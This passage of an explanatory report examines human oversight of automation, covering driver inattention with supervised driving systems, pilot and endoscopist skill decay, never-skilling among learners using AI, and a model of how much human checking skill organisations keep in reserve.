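Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the employee pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for harm without giving them the means to prevent it. The employee in Tempe did have the means, since looking up would probably have prevented the crash. But Uber had given one person a job that people are known to do badly, and had removed the colleague who might have noticed.

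### Supervised driving on ordinary roads

Millions of private drivers now do a similar job when they supervise level 2 systems. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants. Drivers looked away from the road more when the system was on, by about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect.

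The evidence that drivers also text or do other tasks more is weaker. The increase was large in simulators but small on real roads, where it could be due to chance. Overall, drivers' mental workload was no lower with the system on, so the common explanation that they stop paying attention because the job is too easy may be incomplete. They could also look away because they trust the system, even when supervising it takes effort.

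Driving automation need not make drivers less aware. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of earlier studies, found that drivers' awareness of the situation got worse when they did other tasks, but that drivers asked to look out for things on the road could be more aware than people driving manually. The difficulty is getting drivers to use their spare attention this way when nobody asks them to.

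Drivers who look away don't always crash, and the machine may prevent some crashes itself. In 2024 IIHS and its sister institute, which analyses insurance claims, studied Nissan and BMW cars with supervised driving systems. They found little evidence that the systems prevented crashes beyond those that ordinary crash-avoidance features already prevented. IIHS president David Harkey called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". The records don't show whether a system was on at the time of a crash, and many drivers use it only on motorways, so the research could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

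Tesla reports a much better result for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which covers city streets as well as motorways but is still level 2. In November 2025 the company reported about five million miles between major collisions with the system on, compared with about 700,000 for American drivers in general. The comparison does not match the roads, the age of the cars or the kinds of driver, and drivers can switch the system off when conditions get difficult, so the difference may not be due to the system. If it were, it would be strong evidence that a supervised machine can work well despite inattentive drivers. Outsiders would need Tesla's mileage by type of road to make the kind of comparison they have made for Waymo's driverless cars.

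In April 2024 the road safety agency NHTSA finished reviewing 956 crashes in which Tesla's older system, Autopilot, was reportedly in use. In 59 of the 109 crashes with enough evidence to judge, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. The agency linked misuse of the system to at least 13 fatal crashes. These cases do not give a crash rate, because nobody counted the times when a driver stepped in and no crash followed.

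In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that Full Self-Driving had run red lights and entered the wrong lanes. Two months later, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the newest version would let drivers text in some traffic, although most American states forbid texting while driving. If the system is now good enough to make this safe, Tesla could accept responsibility for the driving at those times, as level 3 automation requires. Relaxing the checks on drivers' attention while still relying on them to catch the system's errors removes a safeguard without replacing it.

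### Cameras that watch the driver

Many carmakers use a camera to check where the driver is looking. Older systems detect only slight movements of the steering wheel, which a driver can make while reading a phone. In 2022, engineers at the American Automobile Association tested both kinds on the road with drivers who deliberately looked away. Drivers could stay disengaged for about five times as large a share of the trip in cars that monitored the wheel as in cars with a camera. The cameras did not completely prevent determined drivers from disengaging.

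Many systems on sale have much weaker safeguards than they could. In 2024 IIHS rated the safeguards on 14 supervised driving systems, including how well they monitored drivers and how firmly they responded to inattention. It rated 11 poor and none good.

Warnings change behaviour, though drivers may learn to stop the warnings instead of watching the road. In another IIHS study, 14 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot for about a month and received nearly 3,900 warnings to pay attention. They became quicker at stopping a warning before it escalated, but not more attentive. Tesla added stronger warnings to about two million cars in a December 2023 recall, and NHTSA opened another inquiry the next year because crashes continued after the change.

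Better results come from lorry fleets, where the employer can follow up. Fitzharris, Liu and colleagues (2017) studied a camera system that detects when drivers close their eyes for too long. Signs of fatigue fell by about two-thirds when the system sounded an alarm in the cab, and by about 95% when the company also contacted the driver. The drivers were controlling the lorries by hand, and the study counted drowsy episodes, not crashes. Still, the results suggest that a monitor works much better when somebody acts on what it records, which Uber did not do.

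A camera that tracks a driver's eyes can't detect what the driver intends to do. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a nearly perfect driving system on a test track. After about half an hour, the car approached an obstacle that it would not avoid. Twenty-one people (28%) hit it, although they were looking at the road. Some had seen the obstacle and expected the car to deal with it. Reminders kept people's eyes on the road and hands on the wheel but did not ensure that they would act.

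### How much better design can help

Many human factors researchers reply that people fail as monitors because designers give them too little information and too little to do. A better display might show the machine's next action and its confidence level. Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) tested this with 59 people in a driving simulator. Those who could see the car's confidence level took over faster when needed. They also spent less time looking at the road, because they could judge when it was safe to look elsewhere.

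That is a sensible use of attention as long as the machine can detect when it is having trouble. It would do little when the machine is wrong but reports high confidence. The pooled analysis of 18 experiments found no evidence that displays affected how people coped with failures, though it had too few studies to rule out an effect.

An early alert gives a person time to take back control. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) warned drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. With the shorter warning, people reacted faster but handled the car less well, often braking without checking the traffic around them. Uber's software first detected Herzberg less than seven seconds before the car hit her, too late to give the longer warning. Alerts suit a machine that can predict when it will reach its limits, such as at the end of a mapped motorway.

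Designers can also vary the workload by giving the task back to the person from time to time. In another experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had a computer take over one of three tasks for ten minutes and then return it. While the computer had the task, people did better at some of the remaining tasks but noticed at most half of the small irregularities in what the computer was doing. They showed no lasting loss of skill when they took the task back. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) found that ten minutes of manual control made people better at catching the software's failures afterwards, so returning the task seems to restore some attention.

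These were short laboratory sessions in which mistakes hurt nobody. On a road, each period of manual driving exposes passengers to the driver's ordinary errors. A few minutes at the wheel add little risk if the machine is only slightly safer than the driver, and the attention they restore may justify it. But if the machine is much safer, as Waymo's cars appear to be on the streets where they operate, those minutes could cause more crashes than an alert supervisor would prevent.

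## Whether skill fades when the machine does the work

Someone who watches a machine closely can still fail when they have to take over if they have forgotten how to do the job. Bainbridge argued that operators who only watch lose their skill, but she could not say how much or how fast. To find out, researchers have to measure how well operators perform without the machine's help.

An ideal study of whether skill fades would test people before a machine arrives, give it to a random half of them, and test everyone without it months or years later. None of the main studies of pilots or experienced doctors does all of this. Some compare pilots who practise often with pilots who rarely do. Others follow doctors before and after their hospital starts using software, when the mix of patients may also be changing.

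### Which flying skills last

In a study published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without any flying. The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at recalling the steps of a procedure, keeping track of which steps they had done and picturing where the aircraft was.

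Airline pilots fly all the time, but machines now do much of what they once did. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying each, to see whether their skills had faded. The pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different parts of the automation removed. All 16 had learned to fly without an autopilot or a flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to steer, but only two said they even sometimes practised that way now. None practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight management computer, which stores and follows the route.

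The pilots' hand flying was mostly sound. During the arrival, they had 48 courses, 48 speeds and 48 altitudes to hold in total. Flying by hand without the flight director, they missed one course, seven speeds and five altitudes, compared with no courses, four speeds and one altitude on autopilot. Chance could explain the gap, though 16 pilots are too few to rule out a moderate loss. They did worst with some of the automation on. After abandoning a landing, they missed 12 of 32 speeds when they steered by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle on, and two of 32 with both off.

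Navigating without the computer caused more serious trouble, and only one pilot got through the whole exercise without a significant error.

| Task without the navigation computer | Pilots who made a significant error, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Setting the final approach course | 4 |
| Finding the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 |
| Staying above the minimum height | 3 |
| Flying the right heading after abandoning the landing | 6 |

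Nearly all the pilots could still tune the beacon equipment. They made mistakes when they had to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next, tasks the computer normally does for them.

Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the system that would have warned the pilots of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. Nearly every pilot noticed something was wrong, but when the altimeter lagged, five of the 16 did not compare it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and 12 followed it more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. Pilots who said they sometimes practised such failures at their airline did no better than the rest.

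About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% of the time when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep the skill if they follow what the computer is doing. But some pilots may concentrate less than others whether or not a machine is helping them, which could also explain the correlation.

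The experiment has no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation, so it does not measure loss of skill directly. The second pilot was also told not to point out mistakes, although a real colleague would have done so. The contrast between hand control and navigation is more convincing because the same pilots did both, but the navigation tasks may have been harder.

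Some thinking skills fade more than others. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, compared eight pilots who were flying regularly with eight who had been away for 6 to 12 months and eight who had been away for 12 to 24. All 24 flew a stable approach to Los Angeles in the simulator. Those who had been away were worse at remembering how to work the flight computer and the autopilot's modes than at remembering how an aircraft behaves. They were also somewhat slower to collect information and make estimates from it, but their planning did not decline.

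Automation has therefore given pilots new skills that they can forget. But half of the 24 pilots had trouble programming a holding pattern, and their trouble was unrelated to how recently they had flown. The groups were small, and time away from flying is different from flying with automation.

### Recent practice and long experience

Airlines offer a natural comparison, because long-haul pilots make far fewer landings than short-haul pilots. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) reports a test of 126 pilots from one European airline. The airline picked them at random, so the sample did not consist of confident volunteers. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, give the averages for each group:

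| Group | Landings in the past 30 days | Total flying hours | Years since flight school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 16.1 | 3,438 | 5.8 |
| Short-haul captains | 16.6 | 11,276 | 18.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 2.4 | 7,204 | 12.2 |
| Long-haul captains | 3.5 | 14,969 | 24.4 |

Each pilot flew a simulated approach to Munich in gusty wind and low cloud. Eight minutes before touchdown the autopilot and flight director failed, and the pilot had to follow the radio beams to the runway by hand. Short-haul pilots stayed closer to the correct path than long-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total hours or time since flight school did, so the long-haul captains' 15,000 hours did not make up for landing only three or four times a month.

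An earlier report from the same laboratory, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues' *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers on a similar approach. Seven of the captains and two of the first officers strayed further from the path than a licensing test allows. The captains were also 20 years older on average, so the later comparison of four groups is better evidence of the cause.

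Even with four groups, the effect of practice is hard to separate from the effect of the aircraft. Short-haul pilots flew a simulated Airbus A320 and long-haul pilots a simulated A340, which is more than four times as heavy. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, but nobody tested the pilots in each other's aircraft. Short-haul pilots also more often kept correcting small errors, while long-haul pilots were more likely to hold a steady path slightly off the ideal one, which takes less effort. Part of the gap may therefore come from how much error the pilots were willing to tolerate.

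The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of automation, since short-haul pilots use autopilots too, but it does support Bainbridge's premise that skill depends on practice. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues cite a more direct test from 1995, in which Veillette found that airline pilots accustomed to automated cockpits strayed further from the correct path when flying by hand than pilots accustomed to conventional ones.

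Other evidence shows that many pilots fly imprecisely by hand, but does not show that they used to fly better. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation. Their performance fell below the standard for an airline licence, and they had overestimated their own ability. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that at one large airline, 30% of pilots used the rudder excessively after disconnecting the autopilot on approach.

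These results are consistent with the 747 pilots' mostly sound hand flying, because Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as straying 300 feet from an assigned altitude, while the Munich approach revealed much smaller ones. Hand flying seems to become less precise long before a pilot forgets how to do it.

### Air France flight 447

People who worry about lost flying skill often point to Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the two co-pilots at the controls had to fly by hand at high altitude. They raised the nose until the wings stalled. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew did not recover from the stall, and all 228 people on board died.

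French investigators, quoted by FlightGlobal, attributed the excessive control movements to "the startle effect and the emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection", made worse by a lack of training in the delicate handling needed at high altitude. AVweb reports that neither co-pilot had trained to fly the aircraft by hand at that height. They may therefore never have had the skill, which makes this part of the accident closer to never-skilling than to deskilling. The autopilot normally flies the aircraft in cruise, so pilots do not learn the skill in ordinary work, and the airline had not taught it in a simulator.

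Casner and colleagues tested pilots under less surprise. They made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong, but the pilots knew they were taking part in a test. All but one got close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning. Fourteen of the 16 then lowered the nose, the correct first response, but only five added thrust, and half the pilots set off the warning four times or more. Even without a severe shock, many experienced pilots struggled to work out what was wrong, though most avoided the mistake that brought down flight 447. Surprise was probably a large part of the cause of that mistake, but training for surprise alone would still leave pilots poor at diagnosing the fault.

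### Colonoscopy in Poland

Doctors perform many colonoscopies, and each one gives a result that researchers can count. An endoscopist passes a camera into the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. A higher rate means fewer bowel cancers later. AI software can analyse the video as the doctor works and mark anything suspicious.

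The best-known evidence of deskilling among doctors comes from a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, described in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. The 19 endoscopists in the study worked at four Polish centres, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres began using AI at the end of 2021, and after that the doctors had it for some examinations but not others.

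| | Examinations | Share with at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before it arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after it arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI | 734 | 25.3% |

In the 1,443 examinations without AI, the adenoma detection rate fell by six percentage points, or about a fifth. A calculation from the counts gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. If the patients were comparable, the doctors missed adenomas in about six more patients in every hundred.

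But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the published criticisms of this study. Patients examined before and after AI arrived differed in ways that affect how often doctors find adenomas, so the two groups may not have been comparable. Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors spent looking, so they cannot rule out that the doctors hurried when they had no AI. And if the doctors had lost skill, one might expect the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths to fall, but neither fell significantly. This last criticism is weaker for advanced growths, because they are less common and a study of this size could miss a modest fall in their detection.

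The examinations with AI raise another doubt. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, about three percentage points fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered the detection rates both with and without AI. Or AI may have helped little, or the doctors may have become less careful whether or not they were using it. In the later period, the rates with and without AI also differed by about three points, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

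The timing also makes forgetting an unlikely explanation. Lenharo (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that Budzyń and colleagues compared the three months before AI arrived with the three months after. Doctors who have done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and are still doing them, are unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma in three months. Their attention could change much faster. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. In a separate experiment, Troya and colleagues found that endoscopists' eyes travelled less far across the screen with AI, perhaps because the endoscopists were waiting for it to mark something.

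If that is the explanation, the doctors had carried a form of complacency into examinations they did without a machine's help. The patient is no better off, but a doctor who has stopped searching properly needs a reminder more than retraining.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offer a milder interpretation. They argue that a doctor with reliable software may sensibly spend less effort watching each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. That is a reasonable account of how a job might change, but they have no measurements to show that the Polish doctors redirected their effort in this way.

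In a reply published alongside that letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say they designed the study to generate hypotheses and that the field needs rigorous trials to establish whether the effect is real. Sánchez also calls the result a "signal", his term for a finding from a single study or from a design that leaves other explanations open.

### Colonoscopy in Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* and did not find it. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the conflicting results do not come from rival groups of researchers. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Before the study, six of them had each done more than 1,000 colonoscopies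 and seven had each done between 100 and 1,000. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it and made no clear difference to the experienced ones. Afterwards, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. The less experienced doctors' rate ended higher, at 36.3%, but the three who had found polyps least often before AI did 25 or fewer colonoscopies each in the last phase, which pushed up the group's rate. Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors, almost none of the gain remained. Patients were older in the last phase and so more likely to have polyps. The estimate does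 not adjust for this, so it could hide a small loss of skill.

A study that finds no significant loss can still have missed one. For the experienced doctors, Pedersen and colleagues estimated that the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. Starting from a rate of 28.3%, the lower limit works out as follows:

odds before AI = 0.283 / 0.717 = 0.395

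lowest plausible odds after AI = 0.395 × 0.76 = 0.300

lowest plausible rate after AI = 0.300 / 1.300 = 23.1%

So the experienced doctors' detection rate could have fallen by about five percentage points without the study showing it. They would then find no polyp in nearly a fifth of the patients in whom they would once have found one. By a similar calculation, the less experienced doctors' rate could also have fallen by about five points undetected.

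The Polish estimate of a six-point fall is therefore just outside the range consistent with the Norwegian data for experienced doctors. But the Polish estimate is uncertain, and a true fall of two to five points would be consistent with both studies. The comparison is rough because the Polish researchers counted adenomas of any size. If AI makes doctors worse mainly at finding very small growths, the Norwegian measure would not detect the decline.

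The studies also measured unaided work at different points. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, and most then did dozens or hundreds of examinations that count towards the final rate. If a bad habit wears off within a few weeks, it would lower the Polish rate but barely affect the Norwegian one. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. The Polish design is closer to what doctors would face on the day their hospital's software suddenly stopped working.

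Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the software. It did not raise their detection rate, and some found its sound signal disturbing. Doctors who largely ignore a machine probably would not lose skill because of it.

In a much longer Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists at one hospital from 2021 to 2023. The hospital had installed AI in half of its examination rooms, so doctors kept working both with and without it. The researchers compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it, and used a running total of successes and failures to see whether doctors were improving or getting worse. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who started with high detection rates got better at working without it, and those who started with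 low rates stayed about the same.

This result is reassuring for hospitals that use AI only some of the time. It doesn't prove that AI is harmless, because doctors also gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. To separate the effect of AI from that of experience, the researchers would have needed a comparison group of similar doctors who never used AI.

The only clear fall in the three studies appeared within three months in Poland, while Japanese doctors showed none over three years. A quick change in how carefully doctors search, or a change in their patients, fits this pattern better than a gradual loss of skill. None of the three studies tests doctors who have used AI for every patient for years and then have to work without it, though deskilling from lack of practice would be most likely in that group.

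### Skills people never acquire

Never-skilling is easier to study than skill loss. Researchers can randomly assign learners to work with or without a machine and then test them all without it, and they do not need to wait years for an existing skill to fade.

Lenharo describes such a trial, which Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic ran in 2026. Fifty-two software engineers did a basic coding task using a programming library new to them. All could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers who had used AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The AI group did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code.

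That weakness matters if humans are the backstop, because a programmer who checks AI-written code has to find its errors. But the trial was short and the engineers took the quiz soon after the task, so it doesn't show whether they would have caught up with more experience. Engineers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score better than those who had it write the code, though they may have been more curious and would have learned more either way.

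Hamsa Bastani and colleagues more directly tested the way people use AI, with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. During mathematics practice, some pupils had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Others had a tutor, based on the same model, that used hints written by teachers and guided them towards an answer without giving it away. The rest had only their books and notes. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

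| | Practice score compared with no AI | Exam score compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

The pupils with the ordinary chatbot often asked it for the answers and did not realise that they had learned less. The guided tutor avoided that harm but did not raise exam scores, even though pupils using it did more than twice as well during practice. Good results with a machine are therefore a poor guide to what someone has learned, even when the machine is designed to teach.

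Something similar may have happened to the less experienced Norwegian endoscopists, who found more polyps with AI and then returned to roughly their earlier level in the last phase, on average about 17 months after the first. AI may have held them back if doctors at that stage normally keep improving, but it did them no harm if they usually level off by then, as another Norwegian study suggests. We can't tell which happened because there was no comparison group of trainees who learned without AI over the same period.

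Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that pupils who used calculators got better at calculation and problem-solving. A calculator does the arithmetic but leaves the pupil to decide what to calculate, whereas a chatbot can do both. This may explain why the results for the two tools differ, but Margondai and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis, and the calculator studies come from a very different kind of classroom.

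### Accountants after a decade of automation

Lenharo also describes a 2018 study in which Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher in Helsinki, and his colleagues looked at accountants who had relied on an automated system for much longer, more than ten years. The system was conventional software, with no AI. Once it was gone, the accountants found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

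This case is closer to what worries critics of automation than any of the colonoscopy studies, because the software had done the work for years before it became unavailable. But it is a case study of one group, with no test scores from before the software arrived, and it doesn't show how long the accountants would have needed to relearn the tasks. Some of what they had forgotten may have been the steps of an old procedure, which can be written down and so are easier to replace than professional judgement.

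### How strong the evidence is

| Work | Ability | Evidence that people lose it or fail to acquire it |
|---|---|---|
| Airline flying | Precise control by hand | Moderate. Recent practice clearly seems to matter, but few studies isolate automation |
| Airline flying | Navigation and diagnosing faults | Moderate for fading without practice, weaker for automation as the cause |
| Colonoscopy | Finding growths, in experienced doctors | Weak and conflicting |
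| Colonoscopy | Finding growths, in less experienced doctors | Very little |
| Accounting | Routine procedures | Weak, from one case study |
| Programming | Understanding unfamiliar code | Moderate, from one small randomised trial |
| School mathematics | Solving problems alone | Strong for short-term harm from an ordinary chatbot |

There is stronger evidence that machines can stop people from learning skills ("never-skilling") than that they erode skills people already have, mainly because the studies of learning used random assignment. This doesn't mean never-skilling is the larger problem. A pupil who does badly in one exam can study the topic again, but an airline or hospital that trains a whole generation on automated work may have nobody left who can teach the older skill. No one has followed trainees for long enough to know whether that happens.

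Among experienced people, how quickly a skill fades seems to depend more on the type of skill than on the profession. Well-learned movements last longest, although they become less precise. People get worse sooner at remembering procedures and working out what has gone wrong, and a person who takes over from a failed machine needs to do both. It is less clear how quickly people get worse at searching an image for something small. The Polish doctors may have done so within weeks, but that could have been a lapse in attention that better habits would reverse.

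This evidence doesn't give a reliable rate of skill loss. In 1971, four months without any flying was enough to weaken pilots' thinking skills. But airline pilots and endoscopists who use automation still do part of the work, and even three or four landings a month may slow the decline. To know how much skill its staff have kept, an employer will have to test them with the machine switched off.

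## When lost skill defeats the human backstop

If a machine catches nearly every error and rarely fails, an organisation may let through fewer errors than before even though its staff have forgotten how to check. The lost skill becomes dangerous when the machine fails, the work cannot wait and the staff cannot relearn the job in time.

No study has followed an organisation through both a loss of skill and a machine failure, so working out when lost skill defeats the human backstop requires a model. Gan and Gan (2026) built one in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. Li Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

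### Why a better checker leaves less skill

Imagine a software company whose staff review every change to its code with help from an automatic checker. Some changes contain an error of a particular kind, and both the staff and the checker can detect it. The model then works as follows:

1. Staff lose a fixed share of their skill in each period unless they practise or train.
2. Practice costs money, because people check more slowly than the machine does.
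3. While the checker works, skilled staff are useful for the errors it would otherwise miss. A better checker misses fewer, so the same skill prevents fewer errors.
4. The company therefore pays for less practice, and its staff's skill settles at a lower level.

If the checker then fails, the company needs the skill it stopped paying for. In the model, this happens even though nobody is complacent. The managers foresee the loss of skill and bear the full cost of every missed error, but they still let the skill decline because keeping it costs more than it saves on average.

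### Measuring skill with d′

The share of errors a person catches is a poor measure of skill on its own, because someone who rejects everything catches them all. Gan and Gan use a standard measure from psychology, the sensitivity index or d′ ("d-prime"), which also takes account of false alarms:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of errors a person catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound work they reject. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 5% becomes −1.645 and 95% becomes 1.645. A reviewer who catches half the errors and rejects 5% of the sound work has a d′ of 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645. A reviewer who is only guessing rejects sound and flawed work equally often, so their d′ is zero.

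If people and the checker supply independent evidence, the squares of their d′ values add up:

d′² together = d′² of untrained staff + skill from training and practice + d′² of the checker

In Gan and Gan's illustration, untrained staff contribute 0.25, and three checkers of increasing quality contribute 2.25, 6.25 and 16. The false-alarm rate stays at 5%.

The formula gives the benefit of staff skill with each checker. Suppose training raises the staff's skill from 0.48 to 5.12. With the weakest checker, the team then catches 87% of errors instead of 53%. With the strongest, it catches 99.9% instead of 99.3%. A manager who looks only at performance while the strongest checker is working would see almost no benefit from the training.

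### A better average and a worse backstop

Gan and Gan simulated an organisation with each checker. In the simulation, the checker is out of action a fifth of the time, in outages averaging about eight periods, and staff lose 15% of their skill per period without practice. A period has no fixed length. Gan and Gan chose these numbers to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from a real workplace.

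| | Weakest checker | Middle checker | Strongest checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Skill | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors caught five periods later | 77.1% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
| Errors caught ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

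The outage figures assume the checker had worked for a long time before it failed. By then, staff with the strongest checker catch little more than the 12.6% that untrained people would catch.

Whether the strongest checker is still the better choice depends on how often it fails. Let *f* be the share of time it is down, and ignore any recovery of skill during an outage. The share of errors missed is then:

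strongest checker: 0.7 × (1 − *f*) + 78.5 × *f*

weakest checker: 13.2 × (1 − *f*) + 25.0 × *f*

The two are equal when 66 × *f* = 12.5, so *f* is about 0.19. The strongest checker gives fewer misses overall unless it is down more than about 19% of the time, and few organisations would tolerate a service that unreliable.

Recovery during outages makes the strongest checker look even better overall. Gan and Gan's simulation includes a case with outages a fifth of the time, just past that break-even point. Switching from the weakest checker to the strongest in that case would cut the overall miss rate from 15.0% to 8.8%, but raise the staff's miss rate during outages from 23.0% to 41.3%.

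An organisation that handles many small errors can accept that trade, even though the backstop collapses. The trade is a bad one if a single missed error could kill hundreds of people, and the organisation then needs a minimum standard for catching errors during outages, however rare outages are. Gan and Gan calculate that a requirement to catch at least half of the errors at any time would raise the costs of the organisation with the strongest checker by about 15%, from 0.70 to 0.81 units per period. The organisation with the weakest checker meets the requirement at no extra cost, but its costs are already 1.84 units. In this illustration, using the strongest checker and maintaining a reserve of human skill therefore costs less than half as much as using the weakest checker.

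An organisation may not maintain its staff's skill unless someone requires it to. If it bears only 30% of the harm from missed errors, it keeps much less skill than if it bears all the harm. With the middle checker, its staff then catch 23% of errors when an outage begins, compared with 50% under full liability for the harm. The loss is also hard to see in ordinary accounts. *The Capability Transfer* (2026), which models how firms replace junior staff with AI, finds that the wage bill falls whether or not the firm is still training enough people to replace its experts.

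### How much skill an organisation needs in reserve

Retraining after a failure helps only with decisions that can wait for it. Until then, the organisation depends on the skill its staff have when the outage begins, and that skill continues to fade. Gan and Gan give the minimum as:

K ≥ K* / q^(L−1)

K is the stock of skill when the outage begins, and K* is the skill needed to meet the standard. The share of skill that survives each period is q, and L is the number of periods before new training takes effect.

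Suppose the required skill is 1, staff lose 10% of their skill per period, and training takes four periods. The staff must then cope with four decisions, and their skill fades three times between the first and the last. If they start with exactly 1, they meet the standard at the first decision but fall to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 at the next three. To still have 1 at the fourth decision, they must start with 1 / 0.9³ = 1.372, which is 37% above the requirement. If training took eight periods, they would need to start with 1 / 0.9⁷ = 2.09, more than double the requirement.

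In the illustration, an organisation needs a skill of 2.46 to catch half of the errors without the checker. With the same 10% loss and four-period wait, it would need 2.46 × 1.372 = 3.37. The organisation with the strongest checker has 0.48, about a seventh of that.

The reserve can be smaller if trainees are already due to finish, the outage ends early, or checking by hand during the outage keeps skills up. Staff can also reduce it by becoming stricter until the checker returns. If those with the strongest checker reject 20% of sound work instead of 5%, they catch 50.6% of errors at the start of an outage instead of 21.5%. Being stricter does little harm where rejecting work only delays it, but a pilot who has to choose one action cannot use this remedy.

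### How far to trust the model

The claim that a better checker leads to less skill assumes that the two are substitutes, meaning that skill is less useful when the checker is better. Gan and Gan prove that this assumption holds in their model if staff may reject more than about 2.3% of sound work, or if the checker, with only untrained help, catches at least half of the errors. The assumption can fail when the checker is weak and the limit on false alarms is strict. In that case, neither the staff nor the checker alone provides enough evidence to justify an alarm, so improving one makes the other more useful.

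It can also fail if only an expert can make good use of the machine. In *The Augmentation Trap*, Caosun and Aral (2026) divide an AI tool's benefit into a part that every user gets and a part that grows with the user's expertise. If the second part is large, a firm that buys a better tool has more reason to keep its experts. But they find that a firm can foresee the loss of skill and still rationally adopt the tool.

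The evidence is mixed on whether AI substitutes for skill. In the Norwegian colonoscopy study, AI helped less experienced doctors but not experienced ones, as expected if AI substitutes for skill. But in the pooled experiments on people working with AI, the pair gained most when the person was better than the AI, which suggests that skill helps people use AI well. An employer could test its own staff with and without the checker. If the checker raises d′² more for skilled staff than for unskilled staff, it is not simply replacing their skill.

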